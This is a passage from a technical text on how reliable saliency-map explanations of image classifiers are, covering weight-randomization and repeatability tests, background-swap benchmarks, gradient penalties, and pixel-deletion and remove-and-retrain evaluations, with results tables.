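$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a window, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. A method that ignored the network and drew random specks would therefore get an almost perfect score. Plain gradients benefit from this because they resemble noise, and SmoothGrad benefits less. If SmoothGrad's maps change less than the raw ones, that alone doesn't make them less faithful.

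A faithful map should also keep some of its structure after randomization. When Binder and colleagues randomized only the upper layers of VGG-16, a lake surface and some grass stayed dark on the map. The lower layers hardly responded to these areas, so the upper layers received little signal from them, whether trained or random. Strong responses also tend to survive randomization. If one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and random weights give the strong group a positive total, the weak group has only about a 3 percent chance of exceeding that total.

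In ResNet-34, shortcuts carry signals past some layers. After the researchers randomized one late layer, the class scores still correlated clearly with the original ones, so a faithful map should also keep some resemblance to the original map. Guided Backpropagation, which fails the weight test, predicted the effect of blurring parts of the image better than the plain gradient did.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the weight test should only pass or fail methods, not rank those that pass. This is compatible with the original proposal, which presented the tests as a check to run before using a method, not as a final judgment of it. Binder and colleagues also cite two studies, by Yona and Greenfeld and by Kokhlikyan and colleagues, in which the same method did well or badly depending on the task and the network.

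Rankings by other measures also need checking. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) tests how consistently a measure ranks explanation methods from one image to the next. If SmoothGrad comes first on one image and last on another, its average score does little to predict how it will rank on a third. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) points out that a measure can be reliable without being valid, so consistent rankings are not sufficient.

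### The weight test on chest X-rays

Radiologists' use of such maps has prompted similar tests on medical images. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) trained Inception v3 to detect pneumonia and pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) in X-rays. They then randomized all the weights and compared the maps from before and after by SSIM. A method passed if these maps were less similar than the trained network's maps of two different X-rays.

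| Method | Pneumothorax: similarity after randomization | Pneumothorax: limit | Pneumonia: similarity after randomization | Pneumonia: limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.250 | 0.239 | 0.173 | 0.200 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 | 0.314 | 0.253 | 0.315 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.355 | 0.359 | 0.234 | 0.299 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 | 0.435 | 0.369 | 0.542 |

SmoothGrad and the plain gradient both passed the test for pneumonia and failed it for pneumothorax, though the plain gradient failed only narrowly while SmoothGrad failed clearly. Guided Backpropagation passed for both conditions, contrary to the 2018 result, but only once no trained layers remained. The results therefore depend on the task and on where the researchers set the limit for passing.

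Arun and colleagues also measured how well the maps matched radiologists' markings of the disease. For pneumothorax, SmoothGrad maps from the trained network matched the markings no better than maps from the random network, and for pneumonia they matched significantly worse. Overlap with the diseased area therefore doesn't prove that a map reflects what the network learned.

A map can also stay the same when the output changes. In Zhang, Chao and colleagues' *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, altered chest X-rays lowered the AUROC of a commercial prototype by 8.6 percent without affecting its maps.

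### Networks that differ only by chance

Training starts from random weights and presents the images in random order, so two runs produce different networks even with the same data and architecture. In 2023, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured how much this affects the maps. They trained 30 networks of each kind and computed

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert},$$

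where $\mu$ is the average of the networks' maps for one image and $\sigma$ holds the standard deviation at each pixel. This signal-to-noise ratio is below 1 if the differences between networks are larger than what their maps have in common. SmoothGrad in this study averaged Integrated Gradients maps instead of plain gradients, so the fair comparison is with the Integrated Gradients column.

| Images and network | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM, top layer |
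|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 0.436 | 0.612 | 0.627 | 0.816 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.555 | 0.742 | 0.789 | 1.593 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet101 | 0.435 | 0.744 | 0.878 | 1.373 |
| Imagenette, VGG19 | 0.585 | 0.725 | 0.724 | 1.370 |
| Imagenette, ResNet18 | 0.589 | 0.695 | 0.681 | 2.363 |
| Imagenette, ResNet101 | 0.444 | 0.577 | 0.470 | 3.171 |

Smoothing helped a little on CIFAR-10 and not at all on Imagenette, but the SmoothGrad figures come from only 50 images. At a ratio of 0.681, the part common to all networks makes up about a third of a map's total squared strength, and the rest differs from one training run to the next.

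The 30 ResNet18 networks had accuracies between 87.4 and 89.1 percent on Imagenette, so these differences don't show up in accuracy. For one photograph of a golf ball, which the researchers picked by hand to show a large difference, the highlights in one network's plain gradient map hardly overlapped with those in the average map. In a separate comparison, giving all networks the same starting weights raised the ratio only from 0.694 to 0.830, so the random order of the images matters too.

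### Why noisy copies do not remove the variation

All of SmoothGrad's noisy copies go through the same network. Let $\theta$ stand for the weights and $n$ for the number of copies. For a single pixel, the variance of the smoothed map across training runs and noise samples is

$$\mathrm{Var}_\theta\Big(\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[M_\theta(x+\varepsilon)\big]\Big) + \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\mathrm{Var}_\varepsilon\big(M_\theta(x+\varepsilon)\big)\Big].$$

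Averaging more noisy copies shrinks only the second term. The first term is the difference between the networks' perfectly smoothed maps, the ones infinitely many copies would give. A higher noise level can change the first term, but only because each map then describes a more blurred version of its network's score.

Suppose two patches of grass have the same brightness, $p = q$, in every training photograph. One network learns to add $2p$ to its score for "cow", and another learns to add $2q$. Both give the same answers on such photographs, but their gradients for the two patches are (2, 0) and (0, 2). SmoothGrad returns exactly these values at any noise level. Both maps are right, because the two networks would respond differently if a shadow fell on only one patch.

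Averaging over networks reduces the variation, but it requires training dozens of networks instead of one. Woerl and colleagues calculate that 30 networks raise the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 5.5 and 50 networks by a factor of 7, which brings every value in the table well above 1.

However, the average map may not describe any individual network. In the grass example it is (1, 1), which shows that networks trained on these photographs tend to use both patches but describes neither network correctly. The average is useful to a scientist who trains classifiers to learn about cows or tumours, but explaining a decision by one particular network still requires that network's own map.

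### Repeatability in medical data

Arun and colleagues also compared maps from two separately trained Inception v3 networks. The networks had almost the same AUROC on pneumonia, 0.936 and 0.940, but their SmoothGrad maps had an SSIM of only 0.270. On pneumothorax, the maps' SSIM was 0.176. Both SSIM values were the lowest among the eight methods tested. Leftover specks may explain some of the difference between the maps, because they lower SSIM even when the broad pattern is the same.

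XRAI, which merges pixels into larger regions, was the most repeatable method, scoring 0.836 on pneumonia. But it failed the weight test on both diseases. Its maps depend heavily on the X-ray itself, which may partly explain why they agreed between two trained networks.

*Signal or noise* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026), a study of heart traces, found the opposite result for SmoothGrad. The team trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses and compared 12 explanation methods. SmoothGrad was the most repeatable, with an average correlation of 0.82 between networks, while most methods scored between 0.41 and 0.65. But after the team randomized all the weights of one network, its SmoothGrad, plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation maps still correlated with the originals.

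Some of the 0.82 may therefore come from the shape of the heartbeat and the architecture rather than from anything the networks learned. Each input was a single representative heartbeat, so the maps could agree more easily than maps of photographs, where objects can appear anywhere. The two studies also used different similarity measures, so we can't tell from them how repeatable SmoothGrad is in general.

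### When smoothing makes two networks look alike

Chance differences between similar networks are one problem. Another is that smoothing can hide a difference between networks that researchers deliberately trained in different ways. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, in *SAM* (2020), compared ordinary versions of ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet with adversarially trained versions, called robust. The robust ResNet-50 classified 56 percent of ImageNet's validation images correctly, and the ordinary one 76 percent. The researchers compared the networks on 1,735 photographs that all four classified correctly.

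The robust networks had fairly clean gradient maps without any smoothing. Bansal and colleagues compared these with the ordinary networks' SmoothGrad maps. As they increased the number of noisy copies from 0 to 800, the average similarity (SSIM) between the ordinary and robust maps rose by a factor of up to about 1.4. With Guided Backpropagation, the similarity for ResNet-50 rose from 0.239 to 0.377, a factor of almost 1.6. The researchers put the overall increase at about 1.5 times and warn that users may wrongly conclude that the networks behave alike.

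The increase in SSIM doesn't prove that smoothing created a false resemblance. Both networks recognise the same objects, and removing specks raises SSIM even if the underlying pattern stays the same. But smoothing does hide how erratic the ordinary network's gradients are, unlike the robust network's, so a comparison of two networks should include their raw maps as well.

Bansal and colleagues also measured how much SmoothGrad's settings affect its maps. They compared maps made from 50 noisy copies of an image, the number beyond which Smilkov and colleagues had seen little change, with maps made from 100 to 800 copies. The average SSIM was 0.79 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.64 for the ordinary GoogLeNet, but above 0.96 for both robust networks. A map that looks settled can therefore still change considerably at the pixel level when more copies are added. Changing the noise level also altered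 the ordinary networks' maps more than the robust networks' maps.

These differences affect whether a map appears to find the object. When the researchers used SmoothGrad maps from the ordinary GoogLeNet to locate objects, the average error was 0.27. Changing only the number of copies made the error for a single image vary with a standard deviation of 0.14, about half the average error. This variation disappears in averages over the whole dataset, because the error can rise for one photograph and fall for another.

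## Does the prediction change when the background changes?

A researcher can test directly whether a network relies on a highlighted region by replacing what the region shows and running the network again. The greyhound photograph is a good candidate for this test, because neither its gradient map nor its Grad-CAM map was enough to determine whether VGG-16 had used the book.

### Testing one highlighted region

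A test of the book takes four steps.

1. Record the class score and the probability of "greyhound" for the original photograph.
2. Replace the book with something that could plausibly lie there, such as a folded blanket, and record both numbers again. Repeat this with other replacements and average the results.
3. Choose about 20 regions of the same size and shape that the map leaves dark and that do not cover the dog. Replace each of them in the same way.
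4. Compare the change for the book with the changes for these control regions.

VGG-16 gave "greyhound" a probability of 0.35. Suppose, as an invented example, that the probability falls to 0.31 without the book, and to 0.32 on average when an unhighlighted control region changes. The fall of 0.04 without the book is then only weak evidence that the network used the book, because it is just 0.01 larger than the average fall for a control region.

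The spread of the control results also matters. If five of the 20 control regions lower the probability by more than 0.04, the book's effect is unremarkable. If none of them does, the book has the largest effect of the 21 regions, which would happen about one time in 21 if the book were no different from the rest.

As with gradient maps, the class score is a safer measure than the probability. The probability could rise just because removing the book lowers the score for ImageNet's book-jacket class.

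Replacing one region at a time can miss the network's reliance on several regions when any one of them is enough to keep the score up. In the earlier example with two patches of grass, the score falls only if dark soil replaces both. A clear change in the score shows that the network relies on the replaced region. The region may still be uninformative about the class, because replacing a suppressor also changes the prediction.

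Researchers still use versions of this test with and without controls. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, define reliance on a visual cue as the fall in the class score when they remove the cue, even if the predicted label stays the same. Their formula does not subtract the effect of the editing itself, although they discard images with conspicuous editing marks.

They also show why it is better to change the image than to block signals inside the network. They ran a network on an image with the cue and on a matched image without it, then copied the internal activity at the cue's location from the second run into the first. This undid most of the cue's effect on the prediction in early layers, but often not in later layers, because the cue's influence no longer depended on that location. Blocking background units late in a network can therefore underestimate how much the network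 uses the background.

Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, do subtract a control. They studied models that answer questions about images, and measured how often the surroundings mislead a model into reporting an absent object. For example, they might erase a cup from a photograph of a laid table and ask whether there is a cup. The control question is about an unrelated absent object in the same edited photograph, so any general damage from the edit affects both questions. Reliance is the error on the first question minus the error on the control.

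Erasing a cup might leave a cup-shaped smudge that affects the model's answer. Placebo edits, made on two models to check for such effects, changed the answers only about a tenth as much as erasing the object did. The reliance scores also predicted which of 18 models more often reported absent objects in unedited photographs, which suggests that the scores are not just a product of the editing.

### Grey, blurred and invented backgrounds

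The result of a replacement test depends on the new background. Using only flat grey, which seems neutral, can hide the effect of a real background. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted cut-out objects onto grey and onto real backgrounds and averaged the results of 20 ImageNet classifiers. Accuracy on airplanes was 4 percentage points lower over clouds than over grey, and 51 points lower over buildings. Replacing clouds with grey would therefore raise accuracy by only 4 points, which would suggest that the background hardly matters, but replacing them with buildings would lower it by 47 points.

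A flat fill also keeps the outline of whatever it covers, which is a problem when researchers remove the object to test whether the background alone is enough. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026), a study of networks that identify individual jaguars, points out that blacking out the animal leaves a jaguar-shaped hole, which still reveals the animal's pose and the framing of the picture.

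A rectangle that covers an object can still reveal something about the object's class. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) trained a network only on objects against black, so it had never seen a real background. They then tested it on photographs in which a rectangle covered the object. It classified about 23 percent of them correctly, compared with 11 percent for guessing, apparently because the size of the rectangle correlates with the class.

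Blurring leaves much of the colour and brightness in place. Xiao and colleagues found that networks did better with a blurred background than with a black one, because the blurred background still contains information about the class. If the score for "cow" stays the same after someone blurs the grass, the network may still be using the grass's green colour.

Inpainting programs fill a gap with realistic content, based on what usually appears there in the photographs they were trained on. Xiao and colleagues avoided them because such a program might fill a gap in a flower with an insect, which would put back evidence for the class "insect". *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) similarly warns that generated backgrounds can contain unwanted objects.

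Pasting in part of a real photograph avoids invented content, but it leaves rough edges and sometimes a rim of the old background. The best safeguard is a control with the same flaws, such as the object pasted onto a different photograph of the same kind of scene or back onto its own background.

### Swapping the backgrounds of a whole dataset

Xiao and colleagues applied such edits to a whole test set. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, to make ImageNet-9. A program then cut out the objects and placed them on other backgrounds. The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on the ordinary photographs and the other on Mixed-Rand, in which the background carries no information about the class.

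| Test images | What they show | Trained on ordinary photographs | Trained on Mixed-Rand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged photograph | 86.0% | 73.2% |
| Mixed-Same | Object on a background from its own class | 73.8% | 71.3% |
| Mixed-Rand | Object on a background from a random class | 53.6% | 71.5% |
| Mixed-Next | Object on a background from one fixed other class | 48.8% | 71.1% |
| Only-FG | Object on black | 63.2% | 74.9% |
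| Only-BG-T | Background, with strips of it covering the object | 40.5% | 14.6% |

The network trained on ordinary photographs loses 32 points of accuracy from Original to Mixed-Rand. It already loses 12 of these points on Mixed-Same, where the new background still fits the class, so those 12 probably come mostly from cutting and pasting. The other 20 points, the difference between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, are the effect of a background from the wrong class. Xiao and colleagues call this difference the BG-Gap.

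The network also classified 40.5 percent of the photographs correctly from the background alone. The network trained on Mixed-Rand classified only 14.6 percent correctly this way and had almost no BG-Gap, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 13 points lower.

Some backgrounds are much more misleading than others. The researchers searched for the worst background for each object, using a network trained on a larger set of ordinary photographs. For 87.5 percent of the objects, they found at least one background that made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. The most misleading insect background made the network label 52 percent of the non-insect objects as insects. Because the researchers looked for the worst backgrounds, these percentages don't measure how often backgrounds mislead the network in ordinary use.

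To find out which photographs depend on their backgrounds, Xiao and colleagues compared the predictions for each original photograph, its Mixed-Rand version (representing the object alone) and its Only-BG-T version (representing the background alone).

| Category | Full photograph | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| BG Required | right | wrong | right |
| BG+FG Required | right | wrong | wrong |
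| BG Fools | wrong | right | wrong |
| BG+FG Fools | wrong | right | right |
| BG Irrelevant | same result as for the object | same result as for the full photograph | either |

For the network trained on ordinary photographs, 35 percent of the images fell into one of the two "Required" categories, and 3 percent fell into "BG Fools". Backgrounds therefore helped the network far more often than they misled it, at least on test photographs that resemble its training data.

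The word "required" is too strong, however, because Mixed-Rand gives the object a new background that may point to another class. A network might recognise a bird on a plain wall and fail only when the bird appears among fish. Pasting errors also put images in these categories, as the 12-point loss on Mixed-Same suggests.

Xiao and colleagues also drew saliency maps of two photographs for both networks. The maps of the network trained on Mixed-Rand highlighted more of the object, which is consistent with its lower reliance on backgrounds. But this was a comparison of only two examples by eye, so it doesn't show how often a viewer could tell such networks apart by their maps.

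### Adding noise to the object or the background

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, compared maps and measurements for many more images. They collected outlines of the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs from ten classes. They added Gaussian noise to either the object or the background and measured each network's accuracy. The standard deviation of the noise was between 12 and 82 percent of the pixel range, so the weakest noise was close to what SmoothGrad uses.

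If $a_{\text{bg}}$ is the accuracy with a noisy background, $a_{\text{fg}}$ the accuracy with a noisy object and $\bar a$ the average of the two, the relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{\text{bg}} - a_{\text{fg}}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}.$$

The RFS is positive if noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does. The denominator is the largest gap possible between the two accuracies, given their average. For example, a network with an accuracy of 90 percent with noise on the background and 70 percent with noise on the object has an RFS of 0.5, because the gap is 20 points and could not exceed 40 at an average of 80 percent. With accuracies of 60 and 40 percent, the gap is also 20 points but could have been 100, so the RFS is only 0.2.

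Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS, much lower than ordinary ResNets, so background noise did them relatively more harm. Networks trained to match images with captions or with altered copies of the same images also had lower RFS. The RFS of vision transformers rose as the noise grew stronger, while that of ResNets stayed about the same. RFS also varied by class, and for many photographs of ships and birds, noise in the background did more damage than noise on the object.

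Moayeri and colleagues took the pixels in each saliency map with at least half the maximum strength and measured their overlap with the object. The average overlap was similar for all networks, even though their RFS values were very different. These were Grad-CAM maps, so the result does not directly apply to SmoothGrad. Individual maps still helped the researchers find images where a network may rely on the background. When they sorted the images by how little of the highlighting fell on the object, they found maps that highlighted water around ships and branches or feeders around birds.

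Adversarially trained ResNets have cleaner gradient maps than ordinary ones. Given the result for these networks, a clean map is not evidence that a network depends less on the background.

Tests with noise don't establish that adversarial training generally increases reliance on backgrounds, because noise leaves a background's content in place. In a later test with swapped backgrounds, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı et al., 2025) found almost the same robustness for 11 adversarially trained networks as for their ordinary counterparts. Xiao and colleagues had earlier found that adversarial training did not reduce the BG-Gap.

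### Current vision networks

Newer networks still lose accuracy when the background changes. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports ImageNet-9 results for three ways of training a ViT-B/16 on images with captions. The three are InfoNCE, which is the training objective behind the widely used image-text model CLIP, and two more recent alternatives, SigLIP and LeVLJEPA. A simple classifier on top of each network learned the nine classes from ordinary photographs. The table compares the results with those of two ResNet-50 networks from the 2020 study.

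| Network | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on nine classes (2020) | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| ResNet-50, trained on all of ImageNet (2020) | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| ViT-B/16, InfoNCE (2026) | 96.0% | 89.4% | 77.3% | 12.1 |
| ViT-B/16, SigLIP (2026) | 96.4% | 89.4% | 78.4% | 11.1 |
| ViT-B/16, LeVLJEPA (2026) | 97.0% | 91.0% | 79.8% | 11.3 |

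The 2026 networks are only slightly more accurate on random backgrounds than the 2020 ones. The BG-Gap can be misleading by itself. The two ResNet-50 networks are about equally accurate on Mixed-Rand, but the one trained on all of ImageNet has a much smaller gap because it loses more accuracy on Mixed-Same. LeVLJEPA has the highest accuracy in every column, yet its gap is slightly larger than SigLIP's.

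More elaborate training does not necessarily reduce the BG-Gap. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) found a larger gap for DINOv2, a network that learned from unlabelled images, than for standard networks trained only on ImageNet. The paper's own model, which selects the relevant parts of the image and then classifies only those parts, reduced the gap to 2.4 points.

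Hesse and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with 326 networks. A network gets a higher "object focus" score if it loses less accuracy when the backgrounds are swapped for ones from other classes. Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to have higher scores. Self-supervised networks, which first learn without labels, averaged 0.88 when only their last layer was then trained on the ImageNet classes, and 0.95 when the whole network was. Ordinary networks averaged 0.93.

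The score of 0.88 is surprising because earlier work found that the attention maps of self-supervised transformers follow objects closely. Hesse and colleagues take this as a sign that attention maps may not be reliable explanations.

### What a fall in accuracy can mean

In a November 2026 study, Li tested whether backgrounds that are hard for some networks are hard for networks in general. Li split 40 ImageNet classifiers into two groups and used the first to find the hardest pairing of eight backgrounds with eight kinds of object, such as trucks on the sea. Li then tested the second group on new photographs with the same pairings. Because pasting alone can disturb a network, Li also pasted every object back onto its own background and dropped the six of 20 classifiers in the second group whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800.

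The remaining 14 classifiers averaged 50.3 percent with random assignments and 43.7 percent with the hardest one. All 14 did worse on the hardest assignment, although the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. The classifiers with the lowest ImageNet accuracy had the largest drops.

Most of the drop in accuracy came from a few combinations, especially airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Trucks rarely appear with the sea in the photo collection Li used, but 37 percent of its airplane photographs include a building. The networks are therefore unlikely to have learned from these photographs to treat buildings as evidence against an airplane. Windows and straight edges may just make an airplane harder to pick out. Accuracy can fall because the new background hides the object, even if the network never used the old background as evidence.

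*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) raises a related objection to a benchmark of animals photographed in common and uncommon surroundings. Most of the errors on it were confusions between similar classes, which may have nothing to do with the background. The wrong label can help show whether the background caused the error. If the network labels a cow on a beach a "seal", the beach is a plausible cause, but if it labels the cow an "ox", it may just have confused two similar animals.

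Control swaps are another way to separate these explanations. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) describes 23,176 composites of birds on land or water, with the bird's position and size fixed. The researchers changed the background either to the other type or, as a control, to another scene of the same type. They then measured the change in the margin, the strength of the network's preference for its original answer. Changing the type moved the margin 1.67 times as much as the control swap for OpenAI's CLIP, 1.56 times for LAION's version of CLIP, and 1.39 times for SigLIP.

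The type of background therefore matters, but swapping in another background of the same type already produces 60 to 72 percent of the effect. Without this control, a reader would have attributed the whole change to the difference between land and water.

A test can also suggest that a classifier relies little on the background. *ICONIC-444*, a collection of 3.1 million images, includes a task with photographs of almonds. Its creators worried that lighting or shadows might differ between the classes, so they replaced the background with uniform blue. The 2026 paper on the collection reports that a ResNet-18 trained on the original photographs did about as well on the blue ones, but reached only about 14 percent accuracy when they removed the almonds instead. Even if a map of this network highlighted the background, there would be little reason to think that the network's predictions depended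 on it.

### Penalising gradients on the background

If background gradients indicated reliance, training a network to have none should stop it from using the background. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, tried this by adding a penalty to the usual training objective:

$$\lambda \sum_n \sum_d \Big( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat y_{nk} \Big)^2.$$

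Here $x_{nd}$ is pixel $d$ of image $n$, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$. The value $A_{nd}$ is 1 if a person has marked the pixel as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training then favours networks with small gradients on the marked pixels.

They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A small network trained without the penalty reached 99.6 percent accuracy on the training images and only 55 percent on the test images. With the penalty applied to the squares, test accuracy was about 96 percent, the same as for a similar network on digits without squares, so in this case removing the gradient on the squares also removed the network's reliance on them.

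It doesn't have to. Suppose the background has a brightness of 0.2 in all cat pictures and 0.8 in all dog pictures, and the score for "dog" contains the term

$$15\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b - 0.4) - 15\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b - 0.6),$$

where $b$ is the background's brightness. The term is 0 for cats and 3 for dogs, and it is flat at both values. The gradient is therefore zero on every training image and the penalty finds nothing to correct, but moving a cat to a bright background raises its "dog" score by 3.

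SmoothGrad could reveal this dependence if $b$ were a single pixel. At a noise level of 20 percent, about 14 percent of the noisy copies land on the slope, and the smoothed gradient is about 2. But if $b$ is the average of 100 pixels, the noise almost cancels and the smoothed map is black as well.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) studied this question with chest X-rays in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. In one task, networks had to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two sources. In training, 90 percent of the sick patients came from one source, and in the test most came from the other. In another task, networks had to detect pneumonia, and the misleading clue was whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. A network that relied on the source in the first task or the beam direction in the second would do badly in the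 test.

The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks in several ways. For "shuffled background", they scrambled the pixels outside the relevant region during training. ActDiff penalises the difference between the network's internal responses to an image and to its scrambled copy. GradMask and the method of Ross and colleagues both penalise gradients outside the relevant region. Overlap measures how well the strongest gradients match the region an expert would use, with 1 as a perfect match. The researchers blurred these gradient maps slightly but did not use SmoothGrad.

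| Training | Enlarged heart: AUROC | Enlarged heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The pneumonia results are the clearest. The ordinary network's AUROC of 0.20 is far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it had learned the misleading clue. GradMask produced the best maps but only raised the AUROC to about 0.5. ActDiff detected pneumonia much better, although its maps matched the relevant region slightly worse than the ordinary network's did. For the enlarged heart, the AUROC varied by 0.03 to 0.09 between training runs, so most of the differences are too small to interpret.

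Viviano and colleagues suggest that filters a network learns inside the relevant region can still respond to similar patterns outside it, which would explain strong background gradients in a network that generalises well. The misleading clue may also lie partly inside the region, because the direction of the beam affects the whole X-ray. A penalty on the background cannot remove that part. The researchers used small, extremely imbalanced datasets, and they caution that maps and performance may agree better elsewhere. Maps and performance did agree in an artificial task they tested, where the misleading clue was a box in a corner.

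Training on images with swapped backgrounds aims to reduce a classifier's reliance on the background. This worked for Xiao and colleagues' Mixed-Rand network, and later methods recombine objects and backgrounds automatically. *ForAug* (2025) trains on such combinations and measures the object's share of the map's total divided by its share of the image's area. This ratio rose for ResNet and for two kinds of vision transformer, with both Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. Because the ratio measures where the highlights fall, measuring reliance still requires a background swap.

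*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports such a measurement for image-text networks. The network was first trained on synthetic images to give similar internal responses to an object whatever the background. It then learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds using only pictures of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. In the test, its accuracy exceeded 90 percent even for the worst combination of bird and background.

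## What happens when the highlighted pixels are removed?

A background swap tests a region that a person has chosen. To compare whole maps, researchers most often remove the highest-ranked pixels in each one and measure how far the class score or the accuracy falls. Different versions of this test have ranked SmoothGrad both first and last among the explanation methods compared.

### The deletion test

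A typical deletion test has five steps.

1. Reduce the map to one value per pixel, for example the largest absolute value among the three colour channels.
2. Rank the pixels from highest to lowest.
3. Replace the top few percent with a filler, such as black, the average colour or a blurred copy of the image, and record the probability of the original class.
4. Replace more and more pixels in the same order until nothing of the original is left.
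5. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve. A small area means that the probability fell quickly, which counts in the map's favour.

*FRInGe* (2026) uses this procedure with a blurred filler. For a 224-by-224 image, each blurred pixel is the average of a 23-by-23 window. The insertion test starts from the blurred copy and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area under the probability curve is better. Some researchers remove the lowest-ranked pixels first, in which case a good map should keep the probability high for as long as possible. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) does this and includes SmoothGrad in its comparison.

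The main flaw of the deletion test is that a photograph with thousands of holes looks unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the missing pixels mattered. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect with a ResNet-50 that classified 76.68 percent of intact ImageNet test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. They then trained a new ResNet-50 on images damaged in the same way, and it reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information about the class was therefore still in the pictures, but the original network could not use it.

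A random ranking contains no information about the network, yet removing pixels in that order almost destroyed the accuracy. Srinivas and Fleuret had the same problem with VGG-16, where removing random pixels changed the output about as much as removing the pixels that several explanation methods ranked highest. They attributed this to the sharp edges that scattered black pixels create, and switched to removing the lowest-ranked pixels. Removing the pixels ranked lowest by their own method, FullGrad, changed the output less than removing those ranked lowest by SmoothGrad and the other methods.

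### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed fixing the flaw by training a new network on the damaged images. Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), uses the original network to compute a map for every training and test image, replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the pixels in each image with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch. If the maps highlight the informative pixels, the new network should be much less accurate.

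The ROAR experiments tested 18 explanation methods on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). Including a version that keeps the top pixels instead of removing them, the experiments required 540 modified datasets and five new networks for each, or 2,700 trained networks in total. The controls were a random ranking of pixels and an edge detector. Each smoothed map combined the maps from 15 noisy copies of an image.

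The table gives the new networks' accuracy for two of the datasets. Networks trained on intact images reached 66.7 percent on Birdsnap and 84.5 percent on Food-101.

| Ranking | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, only top 10% kept | Food-101, top 90% removed | Food-101, only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.1% | 37.2% | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Edge detector | 44.3% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 69.1% |
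| Plain gradient | 56.1% | 57.5% | 78.4% | 78.8% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0% | 64.6% | 83.1% | 83.3% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4% | 55.3% | 8.3% | 73.1% |
| VarGrad | 9.2% | 55.0% | 15.7% | 74.2% |

When 90 percent of the pixels were removed in SmoothGrad's order, the new networks were almost as accurate as with intact images. Removing pixels at random or in the order given by a single gradient map lowered accuracy more, so SmoothGrad did worse than both controls. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than either. On ImageNet, accuracy fell to 11 percent with SmoothGrad-Squared and 10 percent with VarGrad, compared with 67 percent for the single gradient map and 64 percent for random removal.

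In the photographs that Hooker and colleagues inspected, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels all over the image. The researchers could not explain why. Squaring a single map without noisy copies made it only slightly better than random, so squaring alone does not account for the difference.

### Negative gradients survive the removal

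The table contains a clue to SmoothGrad's poor result. On Birdsnap, the top tenth of its pixels was enough for 64.6 percent accuracy, but so was the bottom tenth, which remains when the top 90 percent is removed. If SmoothGrad ranked pixels correctly by importance, the top tenth should have given higher accuracy than the bottom tenth.

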